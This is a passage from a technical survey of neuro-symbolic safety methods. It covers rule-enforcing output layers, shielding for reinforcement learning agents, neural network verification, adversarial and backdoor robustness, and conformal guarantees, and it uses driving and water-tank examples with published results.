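| | semantic probabilistic layer | 100 | 78.2 |

The entropy term is an extra penalty that pushes the network towards more decisive predictions. The figure of 100 per cent follows from the design, so only a programming error could have produced a different result. The last column is the informative one, and it shows that enforcing the rules made more outputs exactly right on all three tasks.

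But an output that obeys the rules can easily be wrong. On the sushi task, the layer always produced a valid ranking, and about four in five were incorrect. On the Warcraft maps, the wrong routes were still valid and nearly as efficient as the best ones. When each square of the map was scored separately, the layer got 96.3 per cent right and the network without rules got 97.7 per cent, but a set of squares can be almost entirely correct and still leave a gap in the route.

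These experiments date from 2022 or earlier, and newer work complicates their findings. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) built a program that generates rules and matching data, so researchers can vary the rules systematically. They found that exact repair by a solver outperformed heuristic correction layers, the family to which CCN+ belongs. But their generator can use the same kind of repair to create its data, which could give the solver an advantage it would lack on real data.

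Their other main result is that, on tasks with yes-or-no outputs, the most accurate method was a sequential model that never received the rules but learned them from the data and almost never broke them. This suggests that some of the violations in the older experiments occurred because the networks predicted each label separately, and that neural networks are not inherently bad at learning rules. Buleshnyi and colleagues also found that DeepProbLog beat a neural baseline when the neural component had low capacity and the rules were informative but not trivially easy to satisfy. Enforcing rules may therefore improve accuracy less as networks get better.

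The case for it as a guarantee doesn't weaken in the same way, because "almost never" is still only a test result.

### The cost of exact inference

Computing P(stop) is an example of weighted model counting. A "model" here is a combination of values that satisfies a formula, and the task is to add up the probabilities of all the models. The problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every such counting problem. The 41 labels in ROAD-R allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, of which 4,985,868 obey the rules.

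The compact structure into which many systems compile K is a circuit, a diagram of additions and multiplications. In the driving example, the compiler can rewrite "red light or pedestrian" as "red light, or no red light and a pedestrian". It then replaces "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication:

P(stop) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

The rewriting is essential because adding the original probabilities would give 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, counting images with both a red light and a pedestrian twice. The alternatives joined by each "or" must exclude one another (determinism), and the parts joined by each "and" must have no concepts in common (decomposability). A circuit with both properties gives the exact answer in time proportional to its size, and a second pass through it gives the derivatives needed for training. Engineers only have to compile K once, because only the probabilities change from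 image to image.

The difficulty is the size of the circuit. For the rule that exactly one of n labels is true, compilation reduces the work from about n² steps to about n. For some other rules, the circuit grows exponentially. Ahmed and colleagues report a circuit size of 10^10 for the Warcraft maps. KLay, a method from 2025, rearranges circuits so that graphics processors can evaluate many parts at once. Marra and colleagues point out that such acceleration doesn't remove the underlying complexity or the computation needed to build the circuit.

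Enforcing a rule doesn't always require computing the exact probability. Giunchiglia and colleagues' solver only had to find one good prediction that obeyed the rules. That problem is NP-complete, so every known algorithm for it can also take exponential time in the worst case, but in their experiments each correction took at most about a millisecond.

### What approximation does to the guarantee

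When exact inference is too slow, the effect of an approximation depends on where engineers use it. An approximation used during training changes what the network learns, but a solver can still check every output afterwards. Marra and colleagues describe a protein design system that trains with an approximation requiring little computation, which lets it handle several thousand interacting amino acids at once. The system then makes its predictions with an exact solver.

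Approximating the inference layer itself is riskier. A-NeSI, for example, trains a neural network to imitate probabilistic inference so that later queries are fast. Such a network can give a forbidden output a small positive probability unless its designers add a symbolic check. A program that instead samples combinations at random and discards the illegal ones returns only legal combinations, but its estimate of P(stop) could be wrong.

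Methods that return certified bounds, such as ApproxDPNL, avoid this problem. They explore the combinations gradually and keep track of the probability that they have not yet examined. In the driving example, suppose that the program starts with the combinations that include a red light. These have a total probability of 0.9 and all require the car to stop. The remaining 0.1 could go either way, so

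0.9 ≤ P(stop) ≤ 1

If the car stops whenever P(stop) is above 0.5, the program can end the search there, because it has proved what the exact calculation would decide without having to consider pedestrians. Marra and colleagues cite an algorithm for weighted model counting that keeps narrowing such bounds until it reaches the required precision or runs out of time. If time runs out while the bounds are still, for example, 0.3 and 0.7, they don't show whether P(stop) is above 0.5, so the engineers need a default action, such as stopping.

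### When the rules are wrong

Hard constraints enforce bad rules as reliably as good ones. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out the rule that pedestrians cross at crossings, because people don't always do so. If an engineer had included it, a detector might still correctly identify a pedestrian crossing the road somewhere else. The correction layer would then have to change one of those labels, and it could delete the pedestrian. A soft constraint would do less damage, because enough training examples of such pedestrians could outweigh the penalty for breaking the rule.

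The usual safeguard against bad rules is to test them before enforcing them. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that held for every labelled box in their 22 videos. This removes many bad rules, but it can also remove good ones. They had to drop the rule that nothing can move both towards and away from the car at once, because some of the human labels were wrong. A false rule can also survive if the videos contain no exception to it.

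Engineers can also decide how strictly to enforce each rule. It makes sense to strictly enforce the rule that a light cannot be both red and green, since exceptions are impossible by definition, and to use a penalty for rules that are only usually true. The rule that the car must stop at a red light describes how the car should behave, which is not always how people drive. If the training data came from drivers who sometimes ran red lights, a system that enforced the rule would match the data less well and its measured accuracy would fall, but that would be a poor reason to drop the rule.

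## How can a system that acts be kept within safe states?

The penalties and layers described so far apply to one output at a time, which is not enough for a system that acts. A car travelling at 50 km/h can output "stop" in every frame after a pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead and still hit them. To keep such a system out of unsafe states, engineers have to restrict its actions before the danger appears.

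Most research on this problem concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The agent's policy gives each action a probability in each state, and training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward. If developers rely on a penalty for crashes, the agent has to crash to learn from it. Marra and colleagues therefore stress that a shield, a component that checks the agent's actions against a specification, can work during training as well as afterwards.

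### Safety games

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a specification, which is a safety requirement in temporal logic such as "always not unsafe", and an abstraction, which is a simplified finite-state model of the environment. The abstraction has to allow everything the real environment can do, but it needs no probabilities or rewards.

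One of their examples is a 100-litre hot water tank. The agent opens and closes an inflow valve and has to learn to use little energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, while 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

A program turns the specification and the abstraction into a two-player game. Each second, the environment picks any water level that the abstraction allows, and then the system picks a valve setting. The system loses if the game ever reaches a state that breaks the specification. The program looks for the winning region, the set of states from which the system can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. It starts with every state that does not break the specification. It then deletes each state where the environment can make a move that leaves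 the system no action sure to keep the game inside the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to delete.

A tank at 94 litres with the valve closed is still safe, but opening the valve could bring it to its limit. The agent would have to leave the valve open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in while none flows out. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Closing the valve risks emptying the tank, since up to 3 litres could drain away before the agent may open it again, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

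In each state, the shield permits exactly the actions that are sure to keep the system in the winning region. Engineers can place it before the agent to list the permitted actions, or after the agent to replace forbidden actions with permitted ones. The second arrangement also works with an agent that has finished training. However, the agent may never learn to avoid forbidden actions, so engineers must keep the shield in place.

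### What the proof covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the abstraction allows every behaviour of the real environment and the system starts in the winning region, then every sequence of states that the environment, the agent and the shield can produce together satisfies the specification. Under the same conditions, the shield always has at least one action to permit. These results hold because every permitted action leads to a winning state, and every winning state has a permitted action. The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so the agent can be a neural network of any size.

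The shield also provably interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which the action would risk breaking the specification.

The proof and the experiments both assume that the shield receives correct facts about the current state, such as the water level. In one experiment, an agent with a deep neural network learned to drive a simulated car around a block. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. In another, an agent played the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. The shielded agent obeyed the rules and scored about as well as the unshielded one.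 These results are good evidence that the method works when the shield is given correct facts, but the experiments did not test the concept extractor.

### Probabilistic logic shields

A car with a camera has to work with probabilities. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, reweight each action by its probability of being safe:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

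Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and π⁺ is the policy after shielding. P_π(safe | s) is the probability that an action drawn from the original policy is safe. A logic program computes the safety probabilities from the probabilities of basic facts, which a neural network supplies. In one of their examples, the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to an obstacle being in front, and under the rules, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

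Suppose that a policy accelerates with probability 0.6 and brakes with probability 0.4, and that these actions are safe with probabilities 0.3 and 0.95.

P_π(safe) = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.56

accelerate: 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.56 = 0.32

brake: 0.4 × 0.95 / 0.56 = 0.68

The probability of a safe action rises from 0.56 to 0.74. Yang and colleagues prove that this kind of reweighting never lowers it.

Shielding makes unsafe actions rarer but does not rule them out. If the car drew a new action from these probabilities ten times a second, it would have a 98 per cent chance of accelerating at least once in the first second. The result also depends heavily on the original policy. One that accelerates with probability 0.999 would still do so with probability 0.997 after shielding.

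The formula has the same form as the semantic probabilistic layer, but uses a probability instead of the yes-or-no test against K. It rules out an action only if the action's safety probability is exactly zero, so Yang and colleagues add a penalty during training, the semantic loss applied to P_π⁺(safe | s). The logic program computes the safety of every available action at once, so the agent can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it.

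They compared their method with an ordinary agent and with an agent whose shield rejects actions outright. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a grid while avoiding fires, and in Pacman the fires move. In Car Racing, it must stay off the grass. The noisy sensors were neural networks with an accuracy above 99 per cent. The table gives the violations each agent accumulated during training, on a scale from 0 to 1 for each environment.

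| Environment | No shield | Rejection, perfect sensors | Reweighting, perfect sensors | Rejection, noisy sensors | Reweighting, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, predictable moves | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, random moves | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
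| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

With noisy sensors, the reweighting agent also earned more reward than the unshielded one in four of the six environments and slightly less in the other two.

The table only weakly supports Yang and colleagues' claim that their shield helps cope with uncertain perception. The shield's advantage over rejection is about as large with perfect sensors as with noisy ones, and it probably comes mostly from training. An agent with a rejection shield updates its policy as if the shield did not exist, while their method accounts for it. Rejection prevented every violation only in the simplest environment, where fires stay still and moves always have the intended effect.

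### Learning with a provable fallback

A safety game needs finitely many states and actions, but a car's speed and steering vary continuously. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents REVEL, which handles continuous states and actions by pairing a neural policy f with a symbolic policy g. The symbolic policy divides the possible states into regions and applies a linear formula in each, which makes it simple enough to verify.

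The proof uses an inductive invariant, a set of states φ with three properties. It includes every starting state, it contains no unsafe state, and the system cannot leave it while following g, even in the worst case. In each state s, REVEL then applies this rule:

if every state that f(s) could lead to is in φ, do f(s); otherwise do g(s)

Either way, the system stays in φ. This does not require verifying the neural network, which matters because the best tools at the time failed to verify any of the networks from the experiments within half an hour.

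A fixed fallback can make an agent overcautious, so REVEL improves the fallback during training. It starts with a symbolic policy that engineers have built and proved safe by hand. It trains a network to copy that policy, and then improves the network by reinforcement learning under the rule above. It then fits a new symbolic policy to the improved behaviour, keeping only candidates it can prove safe. The cycle repeats, and every policy along the way is safe.

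REVEL's proof rules out safety violations on all ten control tasks in the experiments. Two standard methods, DDPG and CPO, each broke the safety requirement on eight of them, although DDPG had a penalty for violations and CPO is designed for safe learning. On an adaptive cruise control task, where a car must follow another closely without hitting it, DDPG averaged 4 violations per run and CPO averaged 673. REVEL performed about as well as DDPG or better on seven tasks, and outperformed a version with a fixed fallback on four. The main drawback was computation time. On the slowest task, updating the symbolic policy took about 7.7 hours, compared with 72 minutes for training the network.

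### Learned models of the environment

REVEL's proof relies on a worst-case model of the environment, which the researchers wrote by hand for each task. Its successor, SPICE (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022, *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*), learns the model from data instead. SPICE then works backwards from the safety requirement to find the weakest precondition, which is the least restrictive condition on the next few actions that guarantees the requirement is met.

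In their example, a car has a speed of 0.9 and the limit is 1. Each step, an acceleration of a adds 0.1a to the speed, with an unknown error of up to 0.01. To stay within the limit for two steps in the worst case, the car needs

0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01 ≤ 1

0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + 0.02 ≤ 1

If the car can coast but not brake, a₁ is at least 0, so a₀ can be at most 0.8. When the agent proposes 1, SPICE substitutes 0.8, the closest permitted value.

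SPICE's safety guarantee is probabilistic. If the learned model's prediction misses by more than its error margin with probability δ, the state after i steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)^i, up to the number of steps SPICE looks ahead. With δ = 0.01, the bound after ten steps is 0.90. The guarantee also assumes that a linear approximation of the model is accurate near the current state.

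On the tasks from the REVEL experiments, SPICE had 89 per cent fewer violations on average than CPO, and 73 per cent fewer than a method that uses a neural network to predict danger. On the mountain-car task, it had 6 violations, while the other two had more than 2,300 each. But it had 286 on cruise control and 1,169 on car racing, more than the neural predictor on both. Some violations may have occurred at the start of training, when SPICE has no model yet and its first policy runs without protection. Since REVEL's proof rules out violations on these tasks, the counts roughly indicate how much safety is lost by learning the model instead of writing it by hand.

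*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) combines a learned model with conformal prediction to check, at a chosen confidence level, whether a system is likely to stay safe over a given number of steps. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets error margins from a model's mistakes on earlier data, so the margins are reliable only if future conditions resemble those in the data. *Learning to Undo* (2025) describes VELM, a system that learns symbolic formulas for the environment and confines the agent to regions it has verified. According to the paper, this approach may not suit very large or highly random environments.

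### How far ahead a shield has to look

A shield that looks only a few steps ahead can let a system drift into a state it cannot safely leave. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 12 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. After one second of hard braking, the car has covered 10.4 metres and is 1.6 metres from the pedestrian, so a shield that looks one second ahead detects no collision. But the car needs another 3.4 metres to stop. The shield has to look ahead at least as far as the car's stopping time, or use a winning region or an inductive invariant, which have no time limit.

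Checking safety more steps ahead takes more computation. Yang and colleagues measured the increase in Pacman, where each extra step requires the shield to track more positions around the agent.

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time (seconds) | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | not measured |

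The second step helped most, and the fourth would be far too slow for a moving car on the hardware they used. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) points out that looking several steps ahead also requires describing future transitions inside the logic program, which may be cumbersome to do exactly. SPICE is limited by its linear approximation, which is accurate only near the current state.

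### When perception is wrong

The pedestrian in poor light shows what happens to a shield when the concepts are wrong. The extractor gives 0.1 for a red light and 0.1 for a pedestrian. A rejection shield that rounds these values to "no" permits acceleration, and its proof still holds for the state it was given. A reweighting shield does little better. If accelerating is safe only when neither concept is present, its safety probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With the earlier policy and the same value of 0.95 for braking, the result is

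0.6 × 0.81 / (0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.56

The shield lowered the probability of accelerating towards a pedestrian only from 0.60 to 0.56. The theorem that reweighting never makes a policy less safe applies to safety as the shield's model computes it, not to safety on the road.

Probabilities help if the network is unsure when it is likely to be wrong. Engineers could then set a stricter threshold for accelerating, though this would have the same drawbacks as lowering the threshold for P(stop). Yang and colleagues checked their sensors' accuracy on only 100 images from simple simulated worlds, so their experiments are not a severe test of faulty perception. A guarantee of safety on the road would also need a bound on the extractor's errors, which would require verifying the network itself.

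### When the model leaves something out

An abstraction that omits a real behaviour invalidates the proof even if perception is perfect. If the tank's valve sometimes let in 3 litres a second instead of 2, opening it at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. A shield for a car might assume that the brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second. On ice, the figure could be 2, and the stopping distance from 50 km/h would grow from 14 metres to 48.

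The shield can also stop working after such an event. Alshiekh and colleagues count it as a win for the system when the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, because the system only has to perform correctly in environments that match the abstraction. Once a state counts as won, the shield permits every action from it. If the level jumped by 3 litres in one second, the shield would no longer block anything. A sensible precaution is to treat any mismatch as an alarm and hand control to a simple backup.

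In a Car Racing experiment, the shield's rules covered grass to the left and right of the car but not the car's inertia, so the car could slide onto the grass after taking only permitted actions. This incomplete model made the system less safe than having no shield. Averaged over both tracks, the agent with a rejection shield and perfect sensors scored 0.76 for violations, compared with 0.58 for the agent without a shield.

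Engineers can reduce this risk by making the model more pessimistic, but the shield then forbids more actions and, in the extreme case, doesn't let the car move at all. The opposite danger, according to the REVEL paper, is that inexpert users who describe the environment or the safety requirement inadequately may feel more secure than they should.

### When no action is safe

If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the state is outside the winning region and a rejection shield has no action to permit. The theorem rules out this state for a system that starts inside the region, so reaching it on the road would mean that one of the assumptions had failed. REVEL's symbolic policy would still produce an action, but that action is not guaranteed to be safe outside φ.

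A reweighting shield can conceal the fact that no available action is likely to be safe. If braking is safe with probability 0.05 and accelerating with probability 0.01, the earlier policy becomes 0.77 brake and 0.23 accelerate. That looks like an ordinary decision, although the chance of a safe outcome is only about 4 per cent. If every safety probability were exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero. Engineers can detect such cases by recording the highest safety probability among the available actions.

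They also have to decide what the system should do then. The specification "always not unsafe" does not help, because it treats all unsafe states as equally bad. The car would hit the pedestrian at about 26 km/h with full braking and at 50 km/h without braking. Both collisions violate the specification equally, so the system needs an additional rule that ranks unsafe outcomes in order to prefer the slower one.

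## Can the neural component itself be verified?

The proofs for rules and shields do not cover the extractor. Covering it requires proving properties of the network itself, which is possible in principle because a trained network is a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and other simple functions. In neural network verification, a program takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. A typical set contains one dashcam image and every image that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel, which is far too many to test one by one.

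The property usually verified is robustness. For a network that chooses among several answers, the verification program looks for the smallest lead that the correct answer's score has over any other score across all permitted inputs. If that lead is positive, no permitted change to the input can alter the answer.

### Exact solving

Many networks consist largely of ReLU neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. Once each neuron is fixed to one of these two cases, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But a network with 1,000 such neurons allows up to 2^1000 combinations of cases. Exact solvers such as Reluplex (2017) and its successor Marabou (2019) search through these combinations and try to discard large groups of them at once. Given enough time, they either prove that the network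 satisfies a given property or find an input that violates it.

Verifying the neural component may take a very long time. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) notes that finding the smallest lead is NP-hard. Guo and colleagues add that the difficulty grows exponentially with the network's depth and width.

### Bound propagation

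A faster approach is to calculate a range for each neuron, one layer at a time. Suppose that a number t describes how much brighter or darker an image becomes, and that a toy extractor scores "red light" as 2a − b, where

a = ReLU(1 + t)

b = ReLU(1 + 2t)

The extractor reports a red light if the score is positive. For every permitted t (−0.3 to 0.3), both sums are positive, so the score is 2(1 + t) − (1 + 2t) = 1.

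Interval bound propagation computes each neuron's range separately. This gives [0.7, 1.3] for a and [0.4, 1.6] for b, so the score lies between 2 × 0.7 − 1.6 = −0.2 and 2 × 1.3 − 0.4 = 2.2. The range includes negative numbers, so the method fails to prove a property that is true. If t stayed between −0.1 and 0.1, the range would be [0.6, 1.4] and the proof would succeed.

The method is sound, since the true score always lies inside the range, but it is incomplete. When it fails, engineers don't know whether the network is fragile or the bounds are too loose. Affine methods such as CROWN produce tighter bounds by keeping a linear formula in t for each neuron. In this example, the terms in t cancel, so they find the exact score of 1.

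Verification tools often work on an exported copy of the network, so their proofs also depend on the export being correct. *TorchLean* (2026) removes this dependence by implementing both kinds of bound propagation in Lean and applying them to the same representation that the computer runs.

### Carrying the bounds through the rules

Suppose that a verifier has proved that, for every permitted change to an image, the probability of a red light stays in [0.7, 0.95] and that of a pedestrian in [0.1, 0.3]. P(stop) rises whenever either probability rises, so its bounds are

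lowest: 1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73

highest: 1 − 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.965

A car that stops whenever P(stop) is above 0.5 will therefore stop for every image in the set.

The form of the calculation matters. The compiled circuit for the same rule computes p(red) + (1 − p(red)) × p(pedestrian). Interval arithmetic on this formula gives

lowest: 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.705

highest: 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.04

The red light probability appears twice here, and the arithmetic combines its highest value in one place with its lowest in the other. The bounds are still sound but looser, and the upper bound of 1.04 is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

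Manginas and colleagues show how hard it is to compute exact bounds. If all the concept probabilities but one are fixed, the circuit's output changes linearly as the remaining one varies. The output therefore reaches its extremes when every probability is at one end of its range. With n concepts, there are 2^n such combinations. The driving rule requires checking only two of them, because P(stop) always moves in the same direction as the probabilities, but other rules may require checking them all. Each check is a weighted model count, which is already hard without a compiled circuit. The combined problem is NP^#P-hard, roughly a hard search in which every step requires solving a hard counting problem. Compiling K in advance removes the hard counting problem but leaves an NP-hard search for each image.

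Even exact bounds computed at the corners of the probability ranges can be too pessimistic, because the extremes may not occur together. For the image whose concept probabilities moved from 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.9, the ranges alone allow 0.1 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian at once, which gives a lower bound of 0.28 on P(stop). If the two probabilities changed linearly together between those values, P(stop) would never drop below 0.77.

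### How far this works in practice

Manginas and colleagues accept looser bounds in exchange for speed. They attach the compiled circuit to the network as extra layers and run interval bound propagation from the pixels to the final probability. Existing verification tools can do this with almost no modification.

They first tested their method on adding handwritten digits, using a small network that recognised 98 per cent of single digits. They compared it with a hybrid that used interval bounds for the network and an exact solver for the rules. The table gives the percentage of sums that each method proved robust when every pixel could change by up to 0.001.

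| Digits in the sum | Interval bounds throughout | Exact solver for the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60 | 90.60 |
| 3 | 86.11 | 86.17 |
| 4 | 81.21 | 81.33 |
| 5 | 76.67 | 78.31 |

Most of the decline comes from having more digits that can go wrong, and very little comes from the looser bounds. If each digit independently had a 95.2 per cent chance of being robust, all five would be robust 78 per cent of the time.

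The exact solver was much slower. When pixels could change by up to 0.01, the hybrid could not verify a single sum of five digits in 72 hours, although it could use up to 1,024 threads and the interval method used one. Marabou took an average of 314 seconds per image for the digit network alone.

The second test used 3,143 dashcam frames from ROAD-R, each 240 by 320 pixels. One six-layer network detected red lights and cars stopped in front with 97.2 per cent accuracy, and another chose between braking and accelerating with 96.3 per cent accuracy. The rules required the car to brake for a red light or a car in front, and to do exactly one of braking and accelerating. Verification took about 0.09 seconds per frame.

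| Largest change to a pixel | Frames proved robust (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82 |
| 0.00005 | 92.68 |
| 0.0001 | 82.64 |
| 0.0005 | 6.21 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 |

The speed is impressive, but the changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one step of brightness in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004. Even the largest change in the table is only a quarter of a step, so any two different 8-bit images are further apart than that. The method proved nothing at that size, and a one per cent change in brightness would be ten times larger. Its bounds may be too loose, so the result doesn't show that the networks are fragile. Manginas and colleagues expect to cover larger changes with tighter propagation methods and with certified training, which optimises a network to be easier to verify.

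The property also does not guarantee that the car stops at red lights. The system's output is the probability that the two networks' answers jointly satisfy the rules. If both networks missed a red light, one would report no light, the other would accelerate, and the rules would still hold. A successful proof therefore shows only that small changes do not bring the networks into conflict.

### Using a second network as the definition

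Proofs about small changes only cover the neighbourhoods of particular images. To prove that a car brakes for every stop sign, engineers would need a definition of a stop sign in terms of pixels, which nobody can write. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose using another network as the definition. They train a specification network g to recognise stop signs, and then try to prove the following about the driving network f:

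for every image x: if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

Their program translates both networks into logical constraints, one for each neuron, and uses a solver to search for an image on which g outputs "yes" and f does not trigger deceleration. If no such image exists, the property holds for all possible images. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample that engineers can inspect.

Xie and colleagues tested very small networks and did not set out to show that the method scales to large ones. For traffic signs, they shrank the images to 16 by 16 pixels, and a typical network had three hidden layers of 12 neurons. The solver proved that whenever the specification network recognised a particular sign, the main network did too. On handwritten digits, the same property failed in every case except one, where the solver ran out of time. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution of the traffic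 signs explains the difference. Another possible explanation is that some specification networks rarely detected a sign. If a specification network never detects one, the property is automatically true.

Xie and colleagues also used an autoencoder as a specification network to exclude unrealistic images. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input and usually does this badly on images unlike its training data. When they limited a property to images that the autoencoder reproduced well, the counterexamples looked like digits, whereas without this limit they were often random noise.

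The proof can only be as reliable as the specification network. If g is meant to recognise pedestrians and misses one, the property does not constrain f on that image, and f may fail to brake. If g detects a pedestrian who isn't there, the solver may report a fault in f when f correctly did not brake. The proof can still be useful when combined with a test of g. If g misses 1 per cent of pedestrians on a certain kind of road, then f can fail to brake for at most 1 per cent of them there, because the proof rules out every other failure.

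The proof therefore shifts the need for testing from f to g. This helps if many manufacturers can share a well-tested g, which Xie and colleagues suggest regulators or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV could provide. They advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, because a proof cannot reveal mistakes that the two networks share. Marconato and colleagues warn that an incorrectly grounded "pedestrian" concept would undermine trust in this kind of verification.

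### Do rules make a system harder to fool?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, for example by slightly altering an image. A robustness proof shows that no such alteration up to size ε can cause a failure. For larger alterations, the evidence comes from experiments.

Rules can pass an error on. In the driving example, suppose an attack on an image of a red light lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.1, while the pedestrian probability stays at 0.2. P(stop) falls from 0.92 to 0.28, and the car does not stop. As with the pedestrian in poor light, K does not correct the error. If the extractor also detected a pedestrian with probability 0.9, P(stop) would still be 0.91, so an attacker would have to suppress both concepts.

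Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, compared purely neural systems with systems built in Scallop, a neuro-symbolic programming language, using the same type of perception network in both. The neuro-symbolic systems were more robust on tasks with known arithmetic operations and high-dimensional inputs, where neural networks struggled to learn the reasoning reliably, but they were not more robust on every task. Neuro-symbolic systems that had learned shortcuts were easier to attack than purely neural ones, even when their accuracy was similar. On a leaf-identification task, attacks of the usual strength, 0.03 per pixel, always succeeded, and no model showed any robustness until the researchers reduced the strength to 0.007. That is still 70 times the change at which Manginas and colleagues could verify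 83 per cent of their driving frames, although the networks and images were different.

An attacker may also tamper with the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) applied four published attacks to DeepProbLog systems and to neural networks with the same image encoder, corrupting 10 per cent of the training examples. The table gives the range of success rates in per cent, excluding one attack on the multiplication task that failed against both kinds of system.

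| Task | Output the attacker wanted | Neural network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two digits | 0 | 93–100 | 91–100 |
| | 24 | 80–90 | 7–10 |
| | 13 | 60–89 | 0 |
| Driving | forward | 51–98 | 59–97 |
| | forward and stop | 42–100 | 0 |

Corallo and colleagues attribute the pattern to reachability, their term for the largest share of cases in which a false concept produces the attacker's output under the rules. In the multiplication task, the attacker controls only one of the two images. An output of 13 is unreachable because no two digits multiply to 13. Making the extractor read a 3 gives 24 only if the other digit is an 8, about one time in ten, while making it read a 0 always gives 0.

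The rules protect the driving task much less because all its concepts come from the same image. They completely blocked the contradictory command "forward and stop" but did almost nothing against "forward", which is more dangerous at a red light. They also gave only limited protection against attackers who would accept any wrong output.

Engineers can look for such weaknesses at the level of concepts. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025), a position paper, proposes searching for inputs on which a network violates known rules about which concepts are sufficient for an output. For example, a network might detect a red octagon with the word "STOP" but not report a stop sign. The paper argues that such tests have a smaller search space than ordinary attacks and could help with retraining or with monitoring a system in use. These tests would not catch an extractor that misses the octagon, the word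 and the sign together.

### Statistical guarantees on concepts

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* applies conformal prediction to a system's future states, but engineers can also apply it to concepts. They need images that are labelled with those concepts and were not used in training. Suppose they have 999 such images and want 95 per cent confidence about "pedestrian". For each image, they record the probability that the extractor gave to the true answer, "yes" or "no". They then find the 50th lowest value, say 0.15. On a new image, they keep every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. If the extractor gives "yes" 0.2 and "no" 0.8, they keep both.

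The theorem behind this method guarantees that the kept answers include the true one with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This holds however inaccurate the extractor is, because the method keeps both answers more often when the extractor is worse.

This guarantee can extend to the outputs of the rules. If the true combination of concepts is among those kept, the output K assigns to it is among the outputs of the kept combinations. In the driving example, if the same threshold applies to red lights, a probability of 0.9 for a red light leaves only "yes", so the car must stop whether or not there is a pedestrian. If the 95 per cent guarantee holds for all the concepts together, and the car goes only when every kept combination allows it, the car will go when it should stop on at most 5 per cent of images.

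Separate guarantees for each concept do not ensure that all the concepts are covered at once. Two guarantees of 95 per cent ensure only that both concepts are covered at least 90 per cent of the time, and twenty do not ensure that all twenty concepts are ever covered together. Engineers can instead set the threshold using the lowest probability the network gives to any true concept value in each image. This provides a single guarantee for all the concepts together, but it usually leaves more combinations to consider.

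The 95 per cent guarantee is an average over all images. If only 2 per cent of images contain a pedestrian, the method could miss every one of them and still meet the guarantee. Engineers can avoid this by setting a separate threshold using images that contain pedestrians. Much higher confidence requires many more labelled images. An error rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999, because with fewer the method can guarantee that rate only by keeping every possible answer.

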